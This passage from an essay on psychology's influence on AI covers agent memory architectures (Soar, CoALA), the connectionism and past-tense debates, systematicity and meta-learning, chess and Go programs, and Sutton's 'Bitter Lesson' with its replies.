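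Defenders reply that they fix the settings across tasks wherever they can, and that programs can learn their own rules. The radar model supports both claims. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), from Soar's developers, an agent taught by conversation uses chunking to learn how to carry out unfamiliar verbs. The defenders' reply is a good answer to the charge that the models can fit anything, at least for memory, where the same equation has worked in many experiments. It is less convincing for AI, because 13 instructions cover only one task, and a general-purpose machine would need instructions for a vast number of tasks.

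### The return in language agents

Language models made much of this hand-written knowledge unnecessary. On its own, a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A language agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model selects, and stores information between calls. Sumers and colleagues compared language models to production systems, because a production rule replaces one string of symbols with another and a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. They proposed a framework, CoALA, that organises language agents the way cognitive architectures organised production rules.

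| Memory | In Soar | In a language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The current situation and goals | Data kept between calls, part of which goes into the prompt |
| Episodic | Snapshots of past situations | Records of earlier interactions |
| Semantic | Facts | Documents, or facts the agent has written down |
| Procedural | Rules | The model's weights and the agent's code |

In each cycle, a CoALA agent can retrieve memories and reason about them to propose and compare actions. It then carries out one of them, which may be writing to long-term memory. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, saves code for new skills. Reflexion, another agent, saves lessons from its failures, such as that the kitchen has no dishwasher. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent change its own procedures is riskier than letting it add facts, because the changes can introduce bugs or undermine the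 designers' intentions.

CoALA describes many agents that people had already built without it, so the fit does not show that their designers borrowed from Soar. Soar's influence is clearer in later work, and by 2026 CoALA had become the standard reference for agent memory, according to *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026). But designers have often taken the names of the memories without the mechanisms. Soar's architecture keeps rules, facts and episodes apart, whereas many language agents put all three in the same store with different tags, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026). *The Missing Knowledge Layer* adds that CoALA gives facts and episodes the same persistence. An agent should keep a finding until better evidence replaces it, but a correction a user made yesterday should fade unless it proves to be part of a pattern.

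Some designers have borrowed equations from cognitive architectures as well as names. *Memory Bear AI* (2025) scores an agent's memories with ACT-R's activation equation and marks a memory for removal when its score falls below a threshold. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) simplifies the equation to a count of successful uses and the time since one of them, adds a term for importance, and describes the result as an engineering approximation. If that time is measured from the latest use, the simplified equation gives the same value to a fact used 4 and 5 seconds ago as to one used 4 and 100 seconds ago, though ACT-R gives the first a higher activation.

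Others combine a language model with Soar itself. In *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products or content, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse and turns the answer into a permanent rule by chunking. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. Both address the shortage of hand-written knowledge, though *CogRec* could also make a bad answer permanent.

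### Whether the borrowed structure helps

Designers usually test a memory by removing it and seeing how much worse the agent does. *SimSkill* (2026) did this with an agent that runs traffic simulations, using two language models and counting the tasks solved.

| Version of the agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | 34 | 16 |
| Semantic memory only | 35 | 19 |
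| Procedural memory only | 37 | 20 |
| Both | 38 | 23 |

With each language model, the gain from having both semantic and procedural memory equaled the sum of the gains from each alone. For DeepSeek, having both also cut the median cost to $0.78, from $1.31 with semantic memory alone and $1.41 with procedural memory alone. These results show that stored knowledge helps, but not that it helps to divide that knowledge as psychologists do, because no version kept the same knowledge in a single store.

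The most useful part of *RecMem* (2026), an agent that answers questions about long conversations, was a store that its designers call "subconscious" memory, which neither Soar nor ACT-R has. The full system scored 81.10. The score fell to 51.88 without this store, to 70.58 without semantic memory, and to 79.94 without episodic memory.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives better support for the old division between records of experience and general lessons. Many agents rewrite their experiences into general lessons after every task, on the assumption that this does no harm. When agents could choose to keep, delete or condense their records, they mostly kept them, and they did better than agents that had to condense. Raw records grow without limit, so an agent will eventually need general lessons too, and the paper recommends keeping the two separate.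 Soar does this by recording episodes automatically and creating rules through a separate process called chunking.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested agents that had to search their memories for their progress on a task. Agents using two such memory systems completed at most 2 of 128 attempts in each condition, and their most common error was leaving something out. Soar and ACT-R avoid this search by keeping the current goal in working memory, where their rules can respond to it in every cycle.

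## Neural networks as models of the mind, from 1986

While Allen Newell and his students were designing Soar around rules, other psychologists came to doubt that the mind stores rules at all. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), compared regular behaviour to a honeycomb. A rule about hexagons describes the honeycomb well, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, not from a rule stored in the wax.

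Rumelhart and McClelland had already built a network that recognised printed words, with units for letters and units for whole words. People identify letters more accurately in a string that looks like English, such as SLET, than in a random one, and so did the network, although it had no spelling rules. Both people and the network did as well with SLNT as with SLET, even though SLNT breaks the rules of English spelling. A theory based on those rules would predict worse results for SLNT.

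Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) fairly described other attractions of networks before attacking the past-tense model. Early theories of thinking had copied the computers of their day, which were fast, reliable and did one thing at a time, whereas brain cells are slow and noisy and work in parallel. Seeing requires weighing many clues at once. People often judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones, and a rule that either matches or doesn't match is a poor model of such judgements.

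### Backpropagation

The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff used to train Adaline, can't train hidden units, because it needs a right answer for each unit and the task gives one only for the output units. But some tasks need hidden units, such as telling whether a row of six switches, each on or off, is symmetrical about its middle. A single switch gives no evidence either way, so a network that only adds up the evidence from each switch can't do this.

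Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) popularized backpropagation in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, though David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found versions of it. Backpropagation works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error and changes that unit's weights accordingly.

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1, the weight from the input to the hidden unit is 0, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output is 0.8. The hidden unit turns the signal x that it receives into a number between 0 and 1 by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a signal of 0 gives 0.5. The output unit passes on what it receives, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The right answer is 1, so the error is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the calculation runs backwards from the output:

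- The weight into the output unit changes by the delta rule, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, and rises to 0.95.
- The hidden unit's share of the error is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, because any change in its output reaches the answer multiplied by the old weight of 0.8.
- The hidden unit responds only partly to a change in its own signal. For this formula the response is output × (1 − output) = 0.25, which reduces 0.48 to 0.12.
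- The weight into the hidden unit changes by 0.5 × 0.12 × 1 = 0.06, and rises from 0 to 0.06.

The network's answer is now 0.49 instead of 0.4. In a deeper network, each layer passes its shares of the error back to the layer before it in the same way.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also showed that hidden units can learn useful categories. They trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the relative, and it did so correctly for the four remaining facts. One hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. The network learned these categories even though the input represented each person by a separate unit and contained no information about generations.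 Most hidden units did not encode nationality, so what the network learned about one family helped it with the other.

Rumelhart was a psychologist and Geoffrey Hinton had studied psychology, and both wanted to explain how the mind represents things. But backpropagation comes from calculus, and Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that in its existing form it was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". By Gerd Gigerenzer's test, backpropagation is not psychological AI, because no theory or finding about the mind went into the algorithm. Its links to psychology are the motive for the work and some of its best-known early uses.

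### Learning the past tense

Rumelhart and McClelland chose the English past tense because psychologists regarded the way children learn it as strong evidence that they learn rules. Young children first use a few common forms correctly, such as "came" and "went". Later they say "comed" or "camed", and if an adult teaches them an invented verb, "rick", they say that someone "ricked". Over several years the correct irregular forms return.

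Rumelhart and McClelland's model had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stood for three features in a row, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. Every input unit was connected directly to every output unit, with 211,600 weights and no hidden units. They trained the model with a version of the perceptron's learning rule, so the most famous psychological model of the revival did not depend on backpropagation.

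Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their past-tense network on the ten most common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of which were regular, and went through the whole list 190 more times. For about 20 rounds after the new verbs were added, the network produced wrong "-ed" forms of the common irregular verbs more strongly than the correct forms. The correct forms then became stronger again, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

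A smaller network, with eight inputs and eight outputs, shows why this happens. Rumelhart and McClelland taught it one regular pattern and one exception, and after 20 rounds it got about 90 per cent of the output units right. They then gave it 18 patterns, of which 17 were regular. Every regular pattern pushed the weights in a similar direction, so after ten rounds the network treated the exception as regular. It began to learn the exception only when it was making few errors on the regular patterns, because a pattern that produces no error no longer changes the weights. After 500 rounds it handled all 18.

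Like preschool children, the network also tended to leave a verb unchanged if it already ended in "t" or "d".

Rumelhart and McClelland tested the network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It correctly produced "wept" and "clung", and made childlike errors such as "catched" and "digged". It also gave "squawked" as the past tense of "squat" and "membled" for "mail". The output units were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but a word can be wrong even when most of its features are right. A later paper that favoured symbolic programs, *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, counted 37 of the 86 answers (43 per cent) as wrong or ambiguous. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that young children in a classic experiment had given invented verbs the regular ending only 51 per cent of the time. That comparison favours the network, which had already mastered 420 verbs, as an older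 speaker would have.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince called the model a tour de force because it made precise predictions without anyone adjusting it along the way, but they argued that it failed as a theory of language.

Many of their objections concern how the model coded words, as unordered sets of three-sound pieces. "Slit" and "silt" have no such piece in common, although they sound alike and languages often turn one kind of sequence into the other, as when English "brid" became "bird". The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" ("straight") and "albalbal" ("ramrod straight"), which consist of the same pieces, so the model could not tell them apart. The coding also made reversing every word, turning "brag" into "garb", as easy to learn as leaving every word unchanged. No known language forms words by reversal, so a good theory of language learning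 should make reversal hard to learn.

Pinker and Prince also complained that the model treated the past tense in isolation. The "-ed" ending sounds like "t" in "kicked", "d" in "slugged" and "id" in "patted", depending on the last sound of the verb. It varies the same way in adjectives made from nouns, such as "hooked", "horned" and "talented", and the plural "s" varies similarly. A general rule about sounds covers all of these, but the network would have to learn each one separately.

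They also rejected the model's explanation of errors like "bringed". The errors appeared as soon as Rumelhart and McClelland expanded the list of training verbs, which raised the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 per cent in one step. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that a child's vocabulary changes less abruptly than this. The model's best-known success therefore depended on how they had chosen to train it.

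Pinker and Prince proposed that people form regular past tenses by a rule and look up irregular ones in memory. McClelland and Patterson later argued that, if this were so, children should begin to use the rule suddenly, and it should apply to every verb regardless of sound or meaning. They read the evidence as showing instead that children acquire the regular ending gradually and that both sound and meaning affect its use.

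*Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) found that a modern network, which reads a word one sound at a time and writes out the past tense in the same way, answered most of the original objections. *Are we there yet?* (2019) also found that such networks overcame many problems of the earlier ones, but found too little evidence that they form words as people do. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) could not say which side had won the debate, but they thought the original model had turned language research towards the statistics of language.

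### Elman's network

The past-tense model had trouble with "albal" because it received a whole word at once and did not represent order. In 1990 the psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman published a network that received words one at a time. At each step it copied the activity of its hidden units into a set of context units, and at the next step the hidden units received this copy along with the new word. The hidden units could therefore carry information forward over several words.

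Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs, and ran them together without marking where each sentence ended. The network's only task was to predict the next word. It couldn't predict the exact word, because many words can follow "woman", but it could learn which kinds of word were likely. The input code contained no information about which words were related.

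After training the network, Elman compared the activity of its hidden units for different words. The nouns formed one group and the verbs another. Among the nouns, living things were separate from objects, and people from animals. When he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", the network responded to it much as it had to "man", without further training. The network had learned something like parts of speech because words of the same kind appear in similar contexts.

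Like Elman's network, today's language models learn by backpropagation to predict what comes next, and they represent words as patterns of activity that reflect how people use them. There is also evidence that they descend from it. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues, who built an influential neural language model for speech recognition in 2010, stated that they used Elman's type of network. But the idea of predicting what comes next in a text is older. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text around 1950, and engineers later built speech recognisers that estimated the next word by counting sequences.

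The differences between Elman's network and current language models are as important as the similarities. Most current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that uses a mechanism called attention to weigh all the earlier words in the input directly, whereas Elman's network compressed the past into a single set of context units. They learn from a vast quantity of human writing instead of sentences built from 29 words, and usually go through further training with feedback. Elman's purpose was also scientific. He wanted to find out how much grammar a learner could pick up from word order alone, and had no plans to build a useful machine.

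### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism in general. They noted that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". This property, systematicity, is easy to explain if thoughts consist of symbols. A mind with symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a way of arranging them, needs nothing more to swap the names. In a network, the activity that represents one thought need not contain separate parts that could be rearranged to make the other.

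Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about explanation, and they did not deny that a network could behave systematically. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine minds whose language has only four sentences, for example "Ann likes Ann", "Ann likes Bob", "Bob likes Ann" and "Bob likes Bob". A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour, but it would not explain why every such mind has all four rather than three. Fodor and Pylyshyn advised connectionists to study how the brain carries out symbolic operations and to leave the theory of thought to others. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) notes that they allowed for some exceptions in language, such as idioms.

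Paul Smolensky, one of their main opponents, agreed that it takes ingenuity to make a network systematic. He proposed building structure into the network's patterns of activity, for instance by multiplying a list of numbers that stands for John by another that stands for the role of lover. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would then have different codes made from the same lists.

In 1997 the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. Eponon and colleagues repeat his example of a computer that has symbols for John, Mary, Jane and loving. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of these. The machine builds its sentences from meaningful parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required, but it is not systematic. One can assume that the program has no such gaps, but one can make a similar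 assumption about a network. Aizawa compared this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which explained why Venus never appears opposite the Sun by stipulating that the two move together. In Copernicus's system this follows from Venus orbiting closer to the Sun than the Earth does.

Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that one can build a symbolic system that blocks some combinations. But this requires an extra restriction, which makes the system more complicated, so they call symbolic systems systematic "by default". Aizawa's machine seems to have such a restriction. Their point weakens his objection, but it doesn't show that symbolic systems must be systematic. It also makes training relevant, because a network might learn a similar default.

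### From SCAN to meta-learning

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested part of the question in 2018 with SCAN, a set of commands paired with actions. "Walk twice", for example, means WALK WALK. Recurrent networks, related to Elman's, carried out new commands almost perfectly after training on a random sample of all the commands. But when their training included "jump" only on its own, they failed on nearly every longer command that contained it, even though they could carry out the same command with "walk".

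*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) compared a transformer with people. Twenty-five participants learned an invented language in which "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the preceding circle three times, "blicket" puts the circle on its right between two copies of the one on its left, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. The participants saw 14 examples and interpreted 10 new instructions. They gave the correct answer in 80.7 per cent of cases, and in 72.5 per cent when the answer was longer than any they had seen.

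The network practised on 100,000 small languages of this type, each with randomly generated rules. The meaning of "dax" changed from one language to the next, so the network had to work out meanings from the examples in its input rather than memorise them. This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Lake and Baroni then tested the network on the participants' language without changing its weights any further. It was right in 82.4 per cent of cases when it produced varied answers, as a group of people does. When it gave only its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right.

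The network also made mistakes like those of the participants, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. This is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had trained it on the same kinds of errors, at about the rates they had observed in people.

They also applied meta-learning to SCAN and to COGS, a similar test in which a program translates English sentences into logic. The table gives the percentage of answers that the same type of transformer got wrong with and without meta-learning.

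| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, familiar kinds of command | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SCAN, new commands with "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, new commands with "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| COGS, familiar words in new combinations | 6.08 | 0.87 |

But the meta-trained network got every answer wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than any in its training data, and when COGS required new and more complex sentence structures.

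### Objections to Lake and Baroni's result

Lake and Baroni announced that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) replies that a single systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never said one was impossible, though a training method that reliably produced such networks would. The paper found that networks trained by Lake and Baroni's method severely lacked systematicity.

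Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the best of Lake and Baroni's published networks on 100 random instructions in the participants' language, each with many different assignments of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one instruction, it was right 16 per cent of the time when yellow was the colour it had seen only in isolation, and 62 per cent when that colour was green, though the colour should make no difference.

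The network failed most clearly on repetition. In its training languages, a word could make a circle appear between two and eight times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "three times" to "nine times" or "once", the network could not learn the new meaning or even copy an answer that was in its input. They also trained a new network, leaving out all rules that produced four circles, and it failed to learn "four times" reliably, although it had practised with three and five.

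They did not run these tests on people, so the comparison is incomplete. Still, an adult who understands "three times" and "five times" would very likely understand "four times". Lake and Baroni had warned that their method would not help a network generalize beyond the range of its training.

Some other evidence supports neural networks as models of the mind. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a meta-trained network correctly handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it also did better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

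The evidence on large language models in this debate is mostly out of date. GPT-4, a 2023 model, got only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, and language models have since found proofs of long-open mathematical conjectures. These proofs make GPT-4's score a poor guide to what its successors can do, though they don't settle whether a model treats "dax" and "wif" alike.

### Is the weakness in the architecture?

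Eponon and colleagues think that networks struggle to recombine familiar parts because of their architecture, and that more data or larger models will not fix this. They build on Aizawa, arguing that a network's design is compatible with both systematic and unsystematic behaviour, so anything that makes it systematic is an addition like Ptolemy's. They include several current techniques among these additions, such as prompting a model to reason step by step and training it on human feedback. They cite as evidence SCAN and a study in which language models specialised in mathematics failed on pairs of simple school problems where the second depended on the answer to the first.

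This is partly right, since nothing in a transformer's design ensures that it will be systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas's network, for example, could repeat a circle eight times but not nine. The evidence fits less well with the stronger claim that the architecture itself causes the failures. The transformer in Lake and Baroni's table failed on 99.27 per cent of the "jump" commands after ordinary training and on 0.22 per cent after meta-learning. The type of network was the same, so the training caused at least this failure. Eponon and colleagues cite the 2018 results but do not discuss the 2023 experiment.

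Their demand for a guarantee is also stricter than the evidence about people supports, since Lake and Baroni's participants gave the systematic answer about four times in five. Defenders of symbols can attribute the other answers to slips of attention or memory, but then a network's mistakes do not by themselves show that its architecture is at fault.

The historical claim that deep learning inherited its faults from cognitive psychology is even weaker. Before 1986, the leading theories in cognitive psychology, such as Newell and Simon's, were about symbols and rules, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were defending that tradition. Connectionists gave up the structure that Eponon and colleagues regret losing. The neglect of structure therefore came from a rebellion within psychology, and psychologists and philosophers were the first to complain about it.

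Eponon and colleagues propose an alternative called ReSynth, with separate components for reasoning, purpose and memory. The reasoning component breaks a thing down into the constraints that govern it, then generates everything that some of those constraints permit. They say that systematicity follows, because each result can be broken down and recombined again. But whether the component generates "Mary loves John" depends on which constraints it extracts from "John loves Mary" and which it keeps. If it extracts and keeps the constraint that the lover must be John, it will handle one sentence but not the other, like Aizawa's machine. Eponon and colleagues have not yet reported an experiment with ReSynth. They also concede that most AI systems in use work without any guarantee of systematicity, and that the need for one in future is "an empirical bet".

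## Game programs that won without imitating people, 1997–2019

Rumelhart and McClelland wanted their network to make the mistakes children make, but people who write game-playing programs usually care only about winning. Games are therefore a good test of Herbert Simon's expectation that a machine would become chess champion by thinking as masters do.

### Two ways to choose a chess move

Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters did not look much further ahead than good club players, or consider many more moves, but the moves they considered were better. Simon attributed this to masters recognising familiar patterns of pieces, and he and William Chase estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. A master therefore seldom needs to examine more than about 100 positions before choosing a move. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), people examine two positions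 a second, while IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million.

Deep Blue grew out of earlier chess machines developed at Carnegie Mellon University, where Simon and Newell worked. One of these machines, Deep Thought, beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and part of its team then moved to IBM. The version of Deep Blue that played Garry Kasparov in 1997 had 480 special chess chips. Each could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). Together they could in principle search about a billion positions a second. In practice they searched fewer, because dividing one search among hundreds of chips wastes effort.

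Speed alone does not let a program look very far ahead. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three by each side, means examining about 1.8 billion positions. Deep Blue used a shortcut called alpha-beta search. Suppose it has found a move that guarantees a score of 3 and starts to examine another. If the opponent has a reply that lowers the score to 0, the program can drop the second move, since the opponent's other replies can't make it better. If the program examines moves in the best possible order, it needs to check only about 86,000 positions.

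Deep Blue relied on human chess knowledge to score the positions where its search stopped. Its scoring formula had about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. The designers took features from chess books, added others to cover known weaknesses of computer players, and adjusted many of the features' weights with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. Its programmer Joe Hoane, quoted by Gigerenzer, denied that it was an artificial intelligence project and credited "sheer speed of calculation". Hsu, who designed the chips, called the speed of each one "secondary", because with so many of them he didn't need the fastest possible chip.

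Simon had hoped both to write down what experts know and to make programs search as experts do. Deep Blue's designers wrote down a good deal of expert knowledge but ignored how experts search. The terms they took from chess books are experts' rules of thumb, which could be found without studying how people think.

### AlphaGo Zero

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround territory. A Go position offers far more moves than a chess position, and nobody had written a good formula for scoring one. The company DeepMind used neural networks to score positions. Its program AlphaGo first learned from 30 million moves by human experts, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*, and then improved by playing itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

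A year later, DeepMind stopped training on human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and random moves and learned entirely from games against itself. For each position, its neural network gives every move a probability and predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before moving, the program explores 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that have turned out well so far. When the game ends, the winning side receives a reward of +1 and the losing side −1.

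Training reduces an error with two parts:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

Here z is the result and v the network's prediction of it. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of the search that went to that move. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.)

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, and predicts a result of 0.2. The search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 continuations on B and the rest on A, and the program wins, which counts as a result of 1. The first part of the error, for the predicted result, is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second, for the move probabilities, is −0.75 × ln 0.3 − 0.25 × ln 0.7 = 0.99, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network gave B a probability of 0.75. Training therefore moves the network towards the choices of its own search, and the improved network then guides a better search.

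After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. This result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better search. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent. It used almost the same method but had started from human games, and it had beaten the world's top-ranked player. DeepMind (2017) reports that after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11.

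The most direct evidence about imitation comes from another comparison in the same work, in which DeepMind's researchers trained an identical network on games that human amateurs had played on an internet server. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within its first 24 hours of training.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, then a leading chess program whose scoring formula human experts had refined. Critics complained that the match settings handicapped Stockfish.

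| Player | Positions per second | Source of its judgement of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Human master | About 2 | Experience and study |
| Deep Blue | 200 million | Chess books, experts' tuning |
| AlphaZero | 80,000 | Games against itself |

AlphaZero contained less human chess knowledge than Deep Blue, but it looked at fewer positions and chose them better, which Silver and colleagues suggested was arguably a more human-like approach. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, compares the neural network to fast, intuitive thinking and the search to slow, deliberate thinking, but adds that nobody knows how similar the human and artificial processes are. By Gigerenzer's test, such a likeness is not evidence that the ideas were borrowed from psychology.

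### "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, the co-developer of temporal-difference learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson", which drew a general conclusion from such victories. Its premises are:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a program will soon have far more of it than it had when a research project began.
2. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and this helps in the short run.
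3. In the long run the gains from built-in knowledge level off, and the knowledge gets in the way of methods that use more computation.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods had overtaken programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features had replaced hand-designed ones. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down. Researchers, he argued, should build in only general methods that let a program discover things for itself.

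Go fits Sutton's argument best. AlphaGo Zero played about 29 million games in 40 days of training. Assuming 200 moves per game, its search explored roughly 9 trillion continuations. Chess in 1997 is a weaker example, because Deep Blue's designers added chess knowledge as well as speed. Four successes also can't establish that built-in knowledge always fails in the end, particularly since Sutton didn't say how long that should take.

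Crair takes the essay to mean that human intelligence has failed as a model for machines and that the association found in pigeons has worked. This leaves out half of Sutton's recommendation, which was search as well as learning. But Crair's reporting also shows that Sutton was no enemy of psychology, which he regarded as his "secret weapon" when he began work in AI. He objected to copying what people know, and had no quarrel with using theories of how animals learn, as he had done himself. (He later made a related complaint about language models.)

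Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied within a week in an essay, "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. Designers of image-recognition networks build in the assumption that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in the picture, and a network that had to learn this would need far more computation. People also design the network for each task and collect the enormous data sets it needs to learn what a person could learn from a few examples. Brooks added that computation was no longer getting cheaper at the old rate, and that people had also designed the special chips that made up for this.

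AlphaGo Zero partly supports Brooks's view. Its network design suited patterns on a grid, and its training used the fact that rotating a Go board doesn't change the value of a position. DeepMind had also chosen a task with exact rules and a clear winner. In the news report *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, David Silver, who led the work, draws a lesson quite unlike Sutton's, saying that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available". AlphaGo Zero played on four specialised chips, a tenth of the number its predecessors had used, but its training took far more hardware.

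The machine-learning researcher Max Welling replied that the need for human knowledge depends on the supply of data. A program can generate as many games of Go as researchers need, because the rules allow a perfect simulation of the game. Where data are scarce or conditions change, researchers have to fill the gaps with what they know.

These replies show that Sutton overstated his case, but they give little support to psychological AI. Brooks was defending engineers' knowledge of images and chips, and a program can depend on human ingenuity at every stage without drawing on a theory of the mind.

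### The argument from flight

Long before Sutton's essay, AI researchers had used the example of aeroplanes to argue that their field could be independent of psychology. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give a well-known version of this argument in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They write that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics, and that no engineer aims to build a machine that flies so much like a pigeon that it fools other pigeons.

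Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings, and he and his brother Orville built gliders with wings that twisted. Orville later played down the debt, comparing learning to fly from birds to learning magic from a magician, whose trick is easy to see only for someone who already knows it. The brothers made their decisive advance in wing design in 1901, when the lift of their gliders fell short of published figures and they tested as many as 200 model wings in a wind tunnel.

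The example of flight and Deep Blue both show that a machine can have an ability without producing it as animals or people do. But neither shows that studying how animals or people do it is useless, and the example of the buzzards suggests that such study may supply one good idea among many.

The analogy between AI and aeroplanes fails in other ways. People can tell whether a machine is flying without referring to birds, just as they can tell who won a game of chess. But some of the things people want from AI, such as a good explanation or a prediction of what a customer will do, depend on how people think, so psychology describes part of the task itself. Engineers also had a theory of lift that applied equally to birds and aeroplanes, whereas AI researchers have no agreed theory of intelligence that covers both people and machines. Aeroplanes can't do everything birds can, such as land on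 a twig, and AlphaGo Zero similarly lacked abilities that human players have, such as learning from a few dozen games or from a teacher's explanation.

### The associative learning paradox

In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), the biologist Johan Lind argues that his fellow researchers on animal minds often dismiss association as too simple to explain clever behaviour, even though computers have used it to reach human level in video games and to beat masters at Go and chess. He calls this the associative learning paradox.

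The psychologist Edward Wasserman set out to resolve the paradox with pigeons. *Resolving the associative learning paradox by category learning in pigeons* (Wasserman, Kain and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes an experiment in which the birds saw discs filled with parallel lines of varying width and tilt, and pecked one of two buttons to choose each disc's category. Only correct answers earned food. On a chart with width on one axis and tilt on the other, the two categories occupied alternate sections of two rings, so no simple rule such as "thick lines go left" would work. The discs never repeated, so the birds could not succeed by memorising them.

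*The pigeon as a model of complex visual processing and category learning* (Wasserman, Turner and Güntürkün, 2024) compares four pigeons with a simple associative model. The birds began at about 50 per cent correct, which is chance, and eventually averaged 68 per cent. In the model, each rewarded answer strengthens the same response to that disc and, more weakly, to similar discs, so errors should be more frequent where the two categories meet. As expected, the pigeons scored 63 per cent near the boundaries and 73 per cent in the middle of the sections.

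The University of Iowa's *Using associative learning, in some ways a pigeon's peck can mirror high tech* (2023) reports Wasserman's guess that people would do badly on this task and probably give up. *The Lords of the Rings*, by O'Donoghue, Broschard and colleagues, tested people and pigeons on an easier version, in which each category filled a whole ring. Both species learned the task, but people seemed to try out simple rules and then abandon them, while pigeons relied on association from the start. Wasserman also says that AI uses the same system as the pigeon "or an equivalent", but the experiment could not test this because it compared the birds with a small model, not with a program like AlphaGo Zero.

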